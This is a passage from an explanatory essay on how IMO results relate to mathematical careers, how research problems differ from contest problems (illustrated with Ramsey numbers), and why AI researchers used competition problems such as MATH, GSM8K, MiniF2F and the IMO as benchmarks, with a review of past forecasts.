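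The test covers only the colour of the medal, or having one at all. Everyone in it had already trained for and competed in the IMO, which could affect a career much more than one additional point does. Jung and Lee, in *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians*, interviewed fifteen former members of Australian teams. Many described the olympiad programme as important in their decision to study mathematics, because it gave them challenging work, mentors and friends with the same interest. However, they were looking back on their own choices, and most said they were drawn to mathematics anyway.

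Contests can also discourage people from pursuing mathematics. In *1980 math olympiad program now* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that his mediocre performance at the 1980 US olympiad training programme, and the discovery that others were better at mathematics, changed his view of where to go in life. If this happens often, some of the link between scores and mathematical careers comes from low scorers choosing other careers.

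Agarwal and colleagues leave the question of cause open. They cite a study by Diana Moreira, which found that an honourable mention in Brazil's public schools olympiad raised the confidence of the winners and their schoolmates. Contestants at that level have much less evidence of their own ability than IMO contestants do, so they may learn more from an award.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

Agarwal and Gaule's second main result is that contestants from poorer countries were less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from high-income countries with the same score in the same year. Of the contestants from high-income countries, 26% took a mathematics doctorate. Under the World Bank's income classification for 2000, the gap was 15 percentage points for low-income countries, 10 for lower-middle-income countries and 4 for upper-middle-income countries. Each IMO point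 corresponds to about 1.1 percentage points in this comparison, so the gap for low-income countries is equivalent to about fourteen IMO points, or two complete problems.

Agarwal and Gaule report that contestants from low-income countries also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Both figures are differences in logarithms read directly as percentages, and converting them exactly gives about 29% and 43%, which are still large gaps. Weaker performance in the competition can't explain the gaps, because contestants from low-income countries scored about three points more on average than those from high-income countries.

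There are several possible explanations. In poorer countries, some students may enter contests mainly to get into a good university, and care less about mathematics. They may also train harder for the IMO, so that the same score reflects less ability, although richer countries usually have better training camps and materials. Universities at home may be weaker, and a well-paid job outside research may be harder to turn down. Agarwal and Gaule cannot separate these causes, but they found that medallists from low-income countries were no more likely to work in other academic subjects, and not clearly more likely to hold a visible job in industry.

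Some evidence supports the explanation that opportunities differ. Agarwal and colleagues report that an earlier study by some of them found that IMO medallists were more productive if they moved to the United States, and that lack of money kept many from studying where they wanted to. Those who move may differ in other ways from those who stay, so moving may not explain all of the higher productivity.

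Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from poorer countries produced research at the same rate as those from rich countries, the group as a whole would produce about 10% more publications and receive about 17% more citations. This rough calculation leaves out the value of what people do outside mathematics, which may be just as great, and whether universities would have jobs for them.

China dominated the IMO for years without producing a Fields Medallist, as an Asia Times commentary noted after Yu Deng and Hong Wang won in 2026. The commentary argues that China provided their early training, but a few research centres abroad provided the mentors and the patience for years of failure. This is an opinion based on two careers, but it fits the idea that a student with a strong result at eighteen still needs the right place to develop.

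### People the contests miss

A study of IMO contestants covers only people who reached the IMO, and few of them are women. Women have historically made up less than 10% of contestants and were still only 10% in 2018, so probably fewer than 470 of the 4,710 people whom Agarwal and Gaule followed were women. The study doesn't report their results separately, so it can't show whether scores predict women's careers as well as men's. Only three women have won the Fields Medal. Mirzakhani, the first, had won gold at the IMO, but Hong Wang, the third, never competed there. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some gifted people dislike contests, and that girls-only events such as the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad may attract more of them.

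Students' opportunities to enter competitions are also uneven. About 18 million pupils take part in Brazil's public schools olympiad, but contests reach few students in parts of Africa, and entry fees are an obstacle in some countries. When Agarwal and Gaule wrote, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent a team to the IMO, though each had more than 20 million people. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants in the study and 64% of the gold medallists.

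The gap between rich and poor countries is therefore larger than the comparison at equal scores suggests, because that comparison leaves out everyone who never had the chance to earn a score. For the same reason, a student's absence from the IMO is very weak evidence about their ability. Agarwal and Gaule stress that success in teenage contests is not necessary for a successful career. Some people come to mathematics later, or dislike exams.

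### Where the other medallists go

Many medallists who could have gone into research chose other careers. Of the fifteen Australians whom Jung and Lee interviewed, seven had doctorates in mathematics, but only five worked in academia. Five worked in technology, three were doctors and two worked in finance. Those who had left mathematics mentioned doubts about their ability, the years of effort a research career demands, and a feeling that they did not fit in. They tended to want quick results that other people could see. Most thought their mathematical talent had stopped developing, yet all were at least content with their careers.

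Larger groups of medallists show a similar spread. *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists* found that about half worked abroad and that more than three quarters of the non-academic jobs were in software, economics or finance. The investor Deedy Das's tally of about 18,000 medallists in mathematics, informatics and physics, reposted on Sina, puts 38 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic. Das traced only about half of them, and people at well-known companies are easier to find than most.

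These careers may be attracting more medallists than they used to. The blogger xquant, in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up*, searched for gold medallists by hand and found that 75–95% of those from the late 1990s had gone on to a doctorate, but only 60–80% of those from the early 2010s. The blogger's best guess is that the share fell because jobs in technology and finance have become more attractive. Both shares are much higher than the two in five with mathematics doctorates in Agarwal and Gaule's data, partly because they include other subjects and probably also because academics are easy to find online.

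The contestants Agarwal and Gaule studied all competed in 2000 or earlier. If fewer of today's gold medallists take doctorates, a high score will predict a research career less reliably than it did then, even if it is just as good a sign of ability.

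## How do research problems differ from competition problems?

Timothy Gowers and Stanislav Smirnov, who have both won a Fields Medal and an IMO gold medal, answered this question in a pair of essays with mirrored titles. Both essays appear in *An Invitation to Mathematics*, which, according to Cut the Knot's review, grew out of the fiftieth IMO, hosted by Germany in 2009.

Gowers (2011), in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?*, notes an obvious difference, which is that most research problems involve university-level concepts that the IMO leaves out. But Gowers argues that the more fundamental differences have nothing to do with subject matter, and draws evidence from Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in anything large enough and has supplied both IMO and research problems. Ramsey theory makes the comparison easy to follow because a single question leads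 in a few steps from a school contest to unsolved problems. Smirnov (2011), in *How do Research Problems Compare with IMO Problems?*, uses arrangements of numbers and colours on networks, and games played with them, to show similarities as well as differences.

### Six people, then eighteen

Any two people at a party are either friends or strangers. The task is to prove that any six of them include three mutual friends or three mutual strangers. *Small Ramsey Numbers* (Radziszowski, 1994) notes that Hungary's Kürschák competition set an equivalent problem in 1947, and the Putnam did in 1953.

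One of the six people is Anna. Of the other five, at least three are her friends or at least three are strangers to her. In the first case, consider three of her friends. If any two of them are friends with each other, those two and Anna are three mutual friends. If no two of them are friends, the three are mutual strangers. The second case is the same with "friends" and "strangers" swapped. Five people are not enough. If they sit at a round table and each is friends only with the two people in the neighbouring seats, no three are mutual friends and no three are mutual strangers.

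Mathematicians write R(k, l) for the smallest number of people that guarantees k mutual friends or l mutual strangers. For example, R(3,3) = 6. Greenwood and Gleason proved in 1955 that R(4,4) = 18. Their proof is longer than the one for R(3,3), but it would still suit a contest.

Any group of nine people includes three mutual friends or four mutual strangers. If someone has at least four friends, either two of them are friends with each other, which makes three mutual friends, or all four are mutual strangers. If someone is a stranger to at least six others, those six include three mutual friends or three mutual strangers, and adding that person to the three strangers makes four. Otherwise, everyone has exactly three friends and five strangers. The numbers of friends would then add up to 27, but the total must be even because it counts every friendship twice.

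In a group of eighteen people, each person has at least nine friends or at least nine strangers among the other seventeen. Any nine friends of one person include either four mutual strangers or three mutual friends, who together with that person make four mutual friends. The same argument works for nine strangers, with friends and strangers swapped.

Seventeen people are not enough, because a group of that size can have neither four mutual friends nor four mutual strangers. Suppose they are numbered from 0 to 16, and two people are friends exactly when their numbers differ by 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 or 16, the nonzero remainders that square numbers leave on division by 17. If we replace results above 16 with their remainders on division by 17, then adding the same number to everyone's number, or multiplying everyone's number by one of these eight remainders, does not change who is friends with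 whom. If there were four mutual friends, these moves could turn them into four that include 0 and 1. But the only people who are friends with both 0 and 1 are 2, 9 and 16, and no two of them are friends. Multiplying every number by 3 turns friends into strangers and strangers into friends, so there are no four mutual strangers either.

### Five friends or five strangers

Nobody knows the value of R(5,5). Since R(4,5) = 25, the argument that worked for eighteen people shows that fifty are enough. In the latest revision of his survey, from April 2026, Radziszowski reports that R(5,5) is at least 43 and at most 46, with strong evidence that it is 43.

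For R(4,4), the counting argument gave an upper limit of 18, and a very symmetrical arrangement of seventeen people happened to show that seventeen aren't enough, so the answer is 18. For R(5,5), the known upper and lower limits don't match, and there are too many cases to check them all. Six people form 15 pairs, which gives only 32,768 patterns of friends and strangers, but 43 people form 903 pairs, which gives about 10^272 patterns.

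Progress has therefore come from cutting down the search. Vigleik Angeltveit and Brendan McKay did this to prove that 48 people are enough. If an arrangement of 48 people avoided both five mutual friends and five mutual strangers, each person would have at most 24 friends and at most 24 strangers, because R(4,5) = 25. Since there are 47 other people, each person would have exactly 24 friends or exactly 24 strangers. Those 24 people would have to form one of 352,366 possible arrangements, with the words "friend" and "stranger" swapped in the second case. Angeltveit and McKay compiled the complete list, used a computer to fit the arrangements together in pairs, and found that none of the results could be extended to 48 people. According to *Breakthrough in Ramsey theory*, a blog post on the result, this took more than two trillion of these "gluing" operations. The proof lowered the bound from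 49, where it had stood since 1997, and Angeltveit and McKay lowered it again to 46 in 2023.

### How fast do the numbers grow?

Since exact values are hard to find, many researchers ask how fast R(k, k) grows as k increases. Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935 that it is at most 4^k. To see why, start with 4^k people, pick one, and keep either that person's friends or the people who are strangers to them, whichever group is larger. Then pick someone from the remaining group and repeat. Each step roughly halves the group, so you can make at least 2k picks. Label each pick "friends" or "strangers" according to the group kept. At least k picks have the same label, and those k people are all friends or all strangers.

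Wigderson recounts in a survey that, for about a decade, mathematicians believed that this bound was far too large and that the true growth was slower than exponential. In 1947 Erdős proved them wrong by showing that R(k, k) is at least about √2^k. In his proof, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people are friends. Any group of k people has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that all of them come out the same is 2 divided by 2^(k(k−1)/2). With √2^k people, adding this chance over every group of k gives less than 1, so at least one outcome of the coin tosses has no group of k who are all friends or all strangers, although the proof doesn't identify that outcome. The proof took only a few lines, but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians were at first reluctant to follow Erdős because they wanted concrete examples.

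Later researchers made small improvements to the upper bound, but nobody could replace the 4 with a smaller number until 2023. Marcelo Campos, one of the four mathematicians who did, told Quanta Magazine (2023), "We were stuck for a very long time." Lu and Wang (September 2026) lowered the bound to 3.69507^k for large k in *Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers*. The base of the lower bound is still √2, or about 1.41. The gap is wide even for modest k. For example, R(10,10) is between 798 and 16,064.

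### More than two kinds of relationship

The 1964 IMO included a version in which seventeen people all write to one another, each pair about one of three topics. Contestants had to prove that some three people all write to each other about the same topic. Any one person writes to sixteen others, so to at least six of them about the same topic. If two of those six also write to each other about that topic, the proof is done. If not, the six use only two topics among themselves, and the problem becomes the party problem.

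With four topics, the same reasoning shows that 66 people are enough, but nobody knows the smallest number that would be enough. For years the best known bounds on that number were 51 and 62. In October 2026, *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3, 3, 3, 3)* (Tatarevic, 2026) lowered the upper bound to 60. Tatarevic reduced the problem to a large set of logical formulas, checked the reduction in Lean, and used two programs to confirm that none of the formulas could be satisfied.

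Researchers also ask how the number grows with the number of topics, c. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, recalls working on an equivalent question long ago. One way to avoid a matching trio is to give each person a different string of c binary digits and have each pair discuss topic k if their strings first differ in digit k. Three people can't all have different values of one binary digit, so this works for 2^c people. A better way uses strings of c/2 digits from 0 to 4, with two topics for each position and the five digits arranged like the five people at the round table. This works for 5^(c/2) people, or about 2.24^c.

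Many mathematicians expected the growth to stay exponential, with some fixed number to the power c as an upper limit. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI proved that it is faster than exponential. Gowers had not necessarily expected to live to see an answer.

### What changes along the way

A contestant who reads "prove that" knows the statement is true and has a proof short enough to write out in the time. Nobody knows whether a group of 43 people can have neither five mutual friends nor five mutual strangers, so one researcher may be looking for such an arrangement while another is trying to prove that none exists. Experts can expect the wrong answer for years, as many did over the growth of R(k, k) and again over the version with many topics. Gowers suggests that someone looking for an example should sometimes try to prove that there isn't one, because the attempt may show what properties the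 example needs. In *Problem Solving and Research*, the mathematicians Tanya Khovanova and Richard Stanley tell students that they may have to learn to value negative answers, since a counterexample rules something out for everyone. Mistakes can also go uncorrected for longer without a marking scheme. Radziszowski complains that some authors still cite a claim on the web that R(5,5) = 50, although others have shown more than once that it is wrong.

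The tools are different too. Ramsey numbers up to R(4,4) need only careful counting, while work on larger cases has used finite geometry, probability theory and enormous computer searches. But Erdős's coin-tossing proof supports Gowers's view that subject matter is not the main difference. A strong contestant could follow the proof in a few minutes. The hard part was coming up with the idea of proving that an arrangement exists without producing one.

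Contest problems also have to be solvable in an hour or two, whereas improving on the 4 in 4^k took 88 years. Khovanova and Stanley warn that people used to quick solutions may get frustrated with research and give up too soon, and they advise measuring progress in small steps. Researchers can, however, put a problem aside, work on several at once, and choose the ones they like, which would be of little help in an exam with three set problems.

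Contestants also start with a finished question, whereas researchers may have to work out what the question is. Fox, in *Ramsey theory*, tells how the Hungarian sociologist S. Szalai noticed in the 1950s that, in any group of about twenty children, he could find four who were all friends or four of whom no two were friends. Before drawing conclusions about children, Szalai asked Erdős and two other mathematicians, who recognised that this must happen in any group of eighteen or more. Someone had to see that the useful question was about numbers rather than friendship.

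Researchers often find their next question by changing an old one, for example by asking for five friends instead of four or allowing a third topic. Khovanova and Stanley describe this habit of generalising but warn against random generalisations of random problems. A researcher has to judge whether an answer would help anyone else, whereas a contestant can leave that judgement to the people who chose the problem.

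Researchers, unlike IMO contestants, usually begin by finding out what others have already done, which in Ramsey theory takes a lot of work. Radziszowski's survey had 28 pages and 208 references when it first appeared in 1994. The 2026 revision has 149 pages and 1,066 references, and does not try to cover the growth results fully.

Finally, an incomplete answer earns a contestant few points, but partial answers make up most of the research record. One example is the question of how R(s, k) grows with k when the number of friends is fixed at s. For s = 4, the upper bound was about k^3 and the lower bound about k^2.5 until 2023, when Sam Mattheus and Jacques Verstraete raised the lower bound to match the upper one, apart from logarithmic factors. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Domagoj Bradač did the same for every fixed s in May 2026. Scientific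 American's *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos* reports that an OpenAI model then removed most of the remaining uncertainty within weeks. None of these results gives the exact value of any Ramsey number, but mathematicians regard them as major advances.

### Where research does look like a contest

Long proofs often contain lemmas, smaller results proved along the way, and some of these would make good olympiad problems. One appears in *Erdős-Szekeres bound for induced Ramsey numbers* (Nenadov, 2026), which extends the 1935 bound to a stricter version of Ramsey's question. In an r by r grid of points, where r is prime and straight lines that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one, there are r² + r lines, each with r points. If about half the points are marked, in any pattern, a line contains about r/2 marked points on average, and the lemma implies that only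 a small share of lines contain fewer than r/4.

As in the problem of the nine numbers, the proof uses a total. It squares the difference between each line's number of marked points and r/2, then adds up the squares for all the lines. Each point lies on r + 1 lines and each pair of points lies on exactly one, so the total can be calculated without knowing which points are marked. It is about r³/4. A line with fewer than r/4 marked points contributes more than r²/16, so there are at most about 4r such lines. If r is 101, that is about 400 of the 10,302 lines.

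A trained contestant might well solve this in an hour if someone set it as a problem. But Nenadov first had to realise that a fact about lines would help build the required network from overlapping pieces. The paper's central step also relies on a known result, the Sauer–Shelah inequality, which limits how varied a collection of sets can be. Nenadov credits an AI model, ChatGPT Astra, with the idea of using it there.

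Terence Tao similarly tells students that someone with olympiad training may be able to finish individual steps of a research problem quickly, but that most of the work is slower. It involves reading, trying known techniques, working through simpler versions and looking for counterexamples.

Research topics can also grow out of rules simple enough for a contest. One of Smirnov's topics is the sandpile model, in which grains of sand sit on the squares of a grid. Any square with four or more grains topples and sends one to each neighbour, and grains that leave the grid are lost. A contestant could prove that the toppling always stops and that the final pile does not depend on the order in which squares topple. Working out how often one extra grain will set off a large avalanche is much harder. Erdős posed thousands of questions, according to Quanta Magazine, and some of these also look like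 contest problems but turn out to be harder.

### Do contests need to resemble research?

G. H. Hardy, a leading British mathematician of the early twentieth century, thought that the Cambridge Mathematical Tripos, an examination in problem solving, did real harm. Cambridge published a ranking of the best candidates until 1909, and students paid private coaches to drill them for the examination. Hardy came fourth in 1898, later campaigned against the ranking, and in 1926 told the Mathematical Association that he wanted to destroy the Tripos rather than reform it. He believed that students had spent their best years on speed and technique while mathematicians in France and Germany developed the modern subject, and that English mathematics had fallen behind as a result.

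This is a serious objection to an examination that decides what students learn for several years. It is weaker against the IMO, which is voluntary and comes before university, though a student who trains for little else could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

As an undergraduate in Russia, Khovanova often heard that problem solving was child's play and that success in research would require a change of attitude. Khovanova and Stanley suggest that the need for this change may explain why some famous problem solvers, even IMO gold medallists, did not become famous mathematicians. They offer no data, and on average gold medallists with doctorates do better in research than other mathematicians. But their advice is mostly about what to expect after contests and doesn't depend on this explanation being right. Tao also encourages students to enjoy competitions, as long as they don't neglect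 the less exciting parts of a mathematical education.

Evan Chen agrees that olympiads are very different from research, but wishes people would stop saying so. Chen compares the two to table tennis and tennis. Nobody thinks less of a table tennis champion for not being a great tennis player, yet people say that olympiad medallists have yet to prove themselves at "real" mathematics. Chen thinks this is partly because researchers happen to use the word "mathematics" for their own work, which makes contests sound like a lesser version of it. Chen argues that olympiads were never meant to produce researchers and are worthwhile anyway, because they give teenagers interesting problems, friends who share their interests, and practice at working hard on something they may fail at.

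Some readers objected that society pays people to do research but not to solve problems that already have solutions. Chen did not think that whether something can be a career is a good measure of its value. But Chen accepted that the comparison with research can encourage students whose parents steer them away from mathematics because of low contest scores, and that people in the olympiad world tend to undervalue anything that isn't a hard technical problem.

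Chen's argument is about whether contests are worth doing, so it doesn't change how they differ from research. Chen also thinks we needn't worry if medallists choose work outside research, because the world needs people who can solve hard problems too much for all of them to spend their time computing the Ramsey number R(6,6), which is known only to lie between 102 and 160.

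## Why did AI researchers adopt competition problems as a test?

AI researchers began testing systems on contest problems years before any system could solve the hard ones, partly because research problems are a poor test of a system that is still bad at mathematics. Research problems have no answer key, and checking a proposed proof takes experts a long time.

### What contests offered

The simplest advantage of competition problems was that they were easy to mark. A program can mark thousands of AIME attempts by comparing numbers, and a blind guess almost always fails because there are a thousand possible answers. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) extended the idea to other kinds of answer. MATH contains 12,500 problems from US school contests, including the AIME. Each solution ends with a boxed answer written to fixed rules,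 and the marking program treats equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same. Automatic marks can also serve as rewards in training.

Marking only the answer has drawbacks. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that models sometimes reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The answer key can also be wrong. Their dataset, GSM8K, contains 8,500 school-level word problems, and one of the three examples printed in the paper has the wrong answer. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six, where three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22, leaving 14, but the printed solution counts 3 extra sodas as drunk and gives 11. A program using that answer key would mark a correct solver wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors.

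A small range of answers also makes some questions easy for a computer. If a question asks for the smallest whole number with some property, a short script can try all thousand possibilities. For this reason, one set of forecasts about MATH scores, discussed below, excluded systems that could run code.

Contests also produce new problems every year, which can't be in the training data of a model that finished training before the exam. Many problems in MATH, however, had been on a public website for years, so they might have been in a model's training data, a risk known as contamination. The organisers of one challenge wanted entrants to publish their AI before the first day of the IMO, which would have ruled out any later adjustment.

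People take the same contests, so an AI's score can be compared with theirs. Most readers don't know how good a score of 28 at the IMO is, but they understand "silver medal". The MATH benchmark had no human scores, so Hendrycks and colleagues made a very rough comparison by giving 20 of its problems to just six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18, making only arithmetic errors.

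Contest problems range from easy to extremely hard. This range is useful because researchers learn little from a test that every system fails or every system passes. MATH has five levels, from the opening questions of a contest for younger pupils to the AIME. In 2021, models scored up to 15% on the easiest level, which gave researchers something to compare even though overall scores were below 7%.

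Competition problems require little background knowledge, so a failure is more likely to reflect weak reasoning than missing facts. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test whether a model could analyse a problem, choose among heuristics and combine them. Earlier datasets included problems such as dividing 1136975704 by −142121963, and language models could already solve most of those.

Finally, the IMO is famous. The organisers of the IMO Grand Challenge called it perhaps the most celebrated mental competition in the world. AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* says that half of all Fields Medallists competed at the IMO, and that its gold medallists are fifty times more likely to win a Fields Medal than a typical Cambridge PhD graduate. The second claim resembles Agarwal and Gaule's finding, but theirs applied only to gold medallists with doctorates. The IMO's prestige has also been useful to companies.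 In 2026 OpenAI sponsored the IMO Association and, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*, gave every gold medallist a year's subscription to its chatbot.

### A gold medal as the goal

In 2019 a group working on Lean launched the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win an IMO gold medal. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, a founder of the challenge, said in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020) that IMO problems were the hardest that clever people could learn to solve somewhat reliably.

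The group proposed to give the AI each problem in Lean and require a proof that Lean could check in ten minutes, which would remove the need for human judges. In *F2F*, on the project's forum, Commelin (2019) asked, half-jokingly, how judges could then explain why the machine deserved its medal.

In 2020 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expected that Lean would "probably get a zero" at that year's IMO. Its library covered most of the first two years of a mathematics degree but lacked some elementary material that the IMO uses. Getting a program to find proofs was harder. The group hoped it could search through possible steps, as chess and Go programs search through moves. But Selsam pointed out that a mathematician, unlike a Go player, must find the right game before looking for the best move in it.

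### Filling in the lower steps

With the IMO so far out of reach, researchers needed tests on which they could measure smaller gains. MATH, released in March 2021, was still too hard. The best model scored 6.9%, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if that trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. That is more than 10^23 times the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time. They concluded that progress would need new methods.

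Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI made GSM8K deliberately easier that October. Its problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Even so, they estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80% by the standard method. They proposed using a second model, a verifier, to score a hundred attempts at each problem and pick the best. This raised performance by about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

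Both extrapolations assumed that methods would stay the same, so neither was a forecast. But methods changed quickly. In December 2023, *TinyGSM* reported more than 80% on GSM8K from small models. The main one had 1.3 billion parameters, millions of times fewer than the GSM8K extrapolation required. It learned from problems that a larger model had written, and a verifier chose among its answers.

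The two datasets also gave conflicting early evidence about whether a model should write out its working. On MATH, models did worse when they wrote a solution before answering. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% with working and 5.2% without. The GSM8K result was the better guide to today's reasoning models, which depend on written working.

Another test, *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), kept the Grand Challenge's formal approach. It consists of 488 problems translated into formal languages, including 40 labelled as IMO problems and others from the AIME, easier contests and MATH. One problem is to prove that if a² + b² = 2, then ab is at most 1. The proof uses the fact that (a − b)² is never negative, which means 2ab is at most a² + b². One of Lean's automatic tools can finish the proof if given that fact, and OpenAI's GPT-f model learned to supply it. With eight attempts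 per problem, GPT-f proved 29.2% of the test problems in Lean. A simple search that used Lean's tools without any trained model proved 18%. In Metamath, a system without such tools, GPT-f proved only 1.6%.

MiniF2F was easier than a real olympiad in some ways. It left out most geometry and combinatorics, which were hard to express formally. If a problem asked for all the numbers with some property, Zheng and colleagues had to include the answer in the statement, so the program only had to prove it. In August 2025, *Thinking Machines* (2025) still described the harder problems as a useful stress test. Since AI systems have now scored full marks at the IMO, MiniF2F probably no longer distinguishes between the best of them.

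AI researchers began using the AIME as scores on the MATH benchmark rose. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combined results from the AIME and two other contests of similar or slightly greater difficulty. The best model scored 88% in mid-2025, while a year earlier models could solve only the easiest of these problems.

That July the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei ranked the main tests by roughly how long a top human needs for each problem:

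| Test | Time for a top human | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.1 minutes | 20.6% for a 6-billion-parameter model (2021) | Over 80% for small models (2023) |
| MATH | 1 minute | 6.9% (2021) | 94.8% (end of 2024) |
| AIME | 10 minutes | Only the easiest problems (2024) | 88%, with two similar contests (2025) |
| IMO | 100 minutes | "Probably a zero" (2020) | 35 of 42 points (2025), then 42 (2026) |

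Wei's figures are approximate, but the last two roughly match the contests' time limits of 12 minutes per question on the AIME and 90 on the IMO. Each figure is about ten times the one before, so a problem at the next level would take a top human around 17 hours, much longer than the IMO allows for a problem.

### A prize for open models

In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, a $10 million fund. Half of it is for the first publicly shared model to perform at IMO gold standard in an approved competition. Renshaw (2023) noted in *AI Math Olympiad Prize* that the big difference from the Grand Challenge was that both problems and solutions would be in ordinary language. Expert markers would grade the solutions as they do at an olympiad.

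The organisers worked toward this goal through smaller contests. The first, in spring 2024, used problems from intermediate school competitions, and a team called Numina won. To win the largest part of the $1.048 million on offer, a team had to solve 47 of 50 problems. Any unclaimed money would go to the next year's prize.

The second contest raised the difficulty to national olympiad level. Rute (2024) quoted the organisers' promise in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* that the problems would be "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation and guesswork would not solve them. A team from the chip maker NVIDIA won. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025) reported that by December 2025, during the third contest, open models were already solving 38 of 50 problems and the reward for solving 47 had risen to $1.59 million. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest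 with six IMO-style problems and expert marking of the proofs.

Meanwhile the largest companies were reaching medal standard outside these schemes. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a silver-medal score of 28, and in 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported 35, enough for gold. Neither 2025 model met the Grand Challenge's conditions, because both were closed and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In *gdm claims gold medal*, a forum discussion started by Thaman (2025), one participant suggested relaxing the rules, since the IMO's own markers had confirmed Google DeepMind's solutions. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a member of the challenge team, said that the challenge's whole purpose had been to promote theorem provers and open-source methods.

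### How the forecasts fared

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create MATH, paid for forecasts of its future scores in August 2021. The forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% in June 2022 and about 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. Wei, then Steinhardt's doctoral student, predicted only 30% for 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

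The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, from Google's Minerva model. Nearly all the progress that forecasters had expected over four years had come in the first. Forecasters did better after they adjusted. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported a score of 69.6% for June 2023, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast. Barnett's (2021) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, closed at 94.8% at the end of 2024.

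Forecasts about the IMO were also too cautious. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, discussed whether an AI could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

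Christiano also wrote down in advance how each outcome should change people's minds. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Yudkowsky would also earn one "bit" of credit, since he had given that outcome a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. But he thought observers might reasonably change their views less than this, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully.

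Yudkowsky won the bet. After the 2025 results, a prediction market based on the exchange resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. It didn't matter that the models were closed, because Yudkowsky had specified that his forecast was about technical capability. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, though, as neither company's model solved Problem 6 in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reported that several systems scored full marks a year later, after the bet's deadline.

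An event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve, so a single surprise doesn't prove that Christiano's forecast was bad. But other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament in which subject experts put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 at 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting, put it at 2.3%. Across four AI questions, including this one and one on the MATH benchmark, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

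### Was the test too convenient?

Some people doubted from the start that a gold medal would be strong evidence of mathematical ability. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on another olympiad's jury argued that a set of specialised programs might win one. The IMO jury chooses problems that are hard for people, but some of these are easy for a machine. For example, a geometry program could turn diagrams into equations and solve them. The commenter thought dedicated tools might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without any of the ability needed for the last problem. Christiano agreed that solving the hardest problem would be quite a bit harder for an AI than winning gold.

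The 2025 models scored exactly 35, but they were language models working in ordinary language rather than a set of specialised programs. This addressed the commenter's main worry, but not Epoch AI's objection that the five problems the models solved were unusually easy as a group.

Mathematicians raised a broader doubt that summer. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* contrasted the nine hours of the IMO with the nine years that a research problem can take. It quoted Buzzard, who won gold in 1987 and recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as a student, he was no help at all to the research mathematicians there. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results or how much computing power the models had used.

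Researchers who used the tests could reply that they had claimed less than this. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure problem solving, and Christiano had said that the bet would reveal little about "deep facts about intelligence". The IMO was also not an especially convenient test by 2025. Wei argued that it mattered because its proofs run to several pages and no simple program can mark them.

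The weaker argument for using competition problems was their prestige. IMO scores predict research success among people, but a teenager who wins gold has usually also shown curiosity and persistence, and goes on to study mathematics for years. A program could score as well without any of that, so the link between people's IMO scores and Fields Medals was never good evidence about machines.

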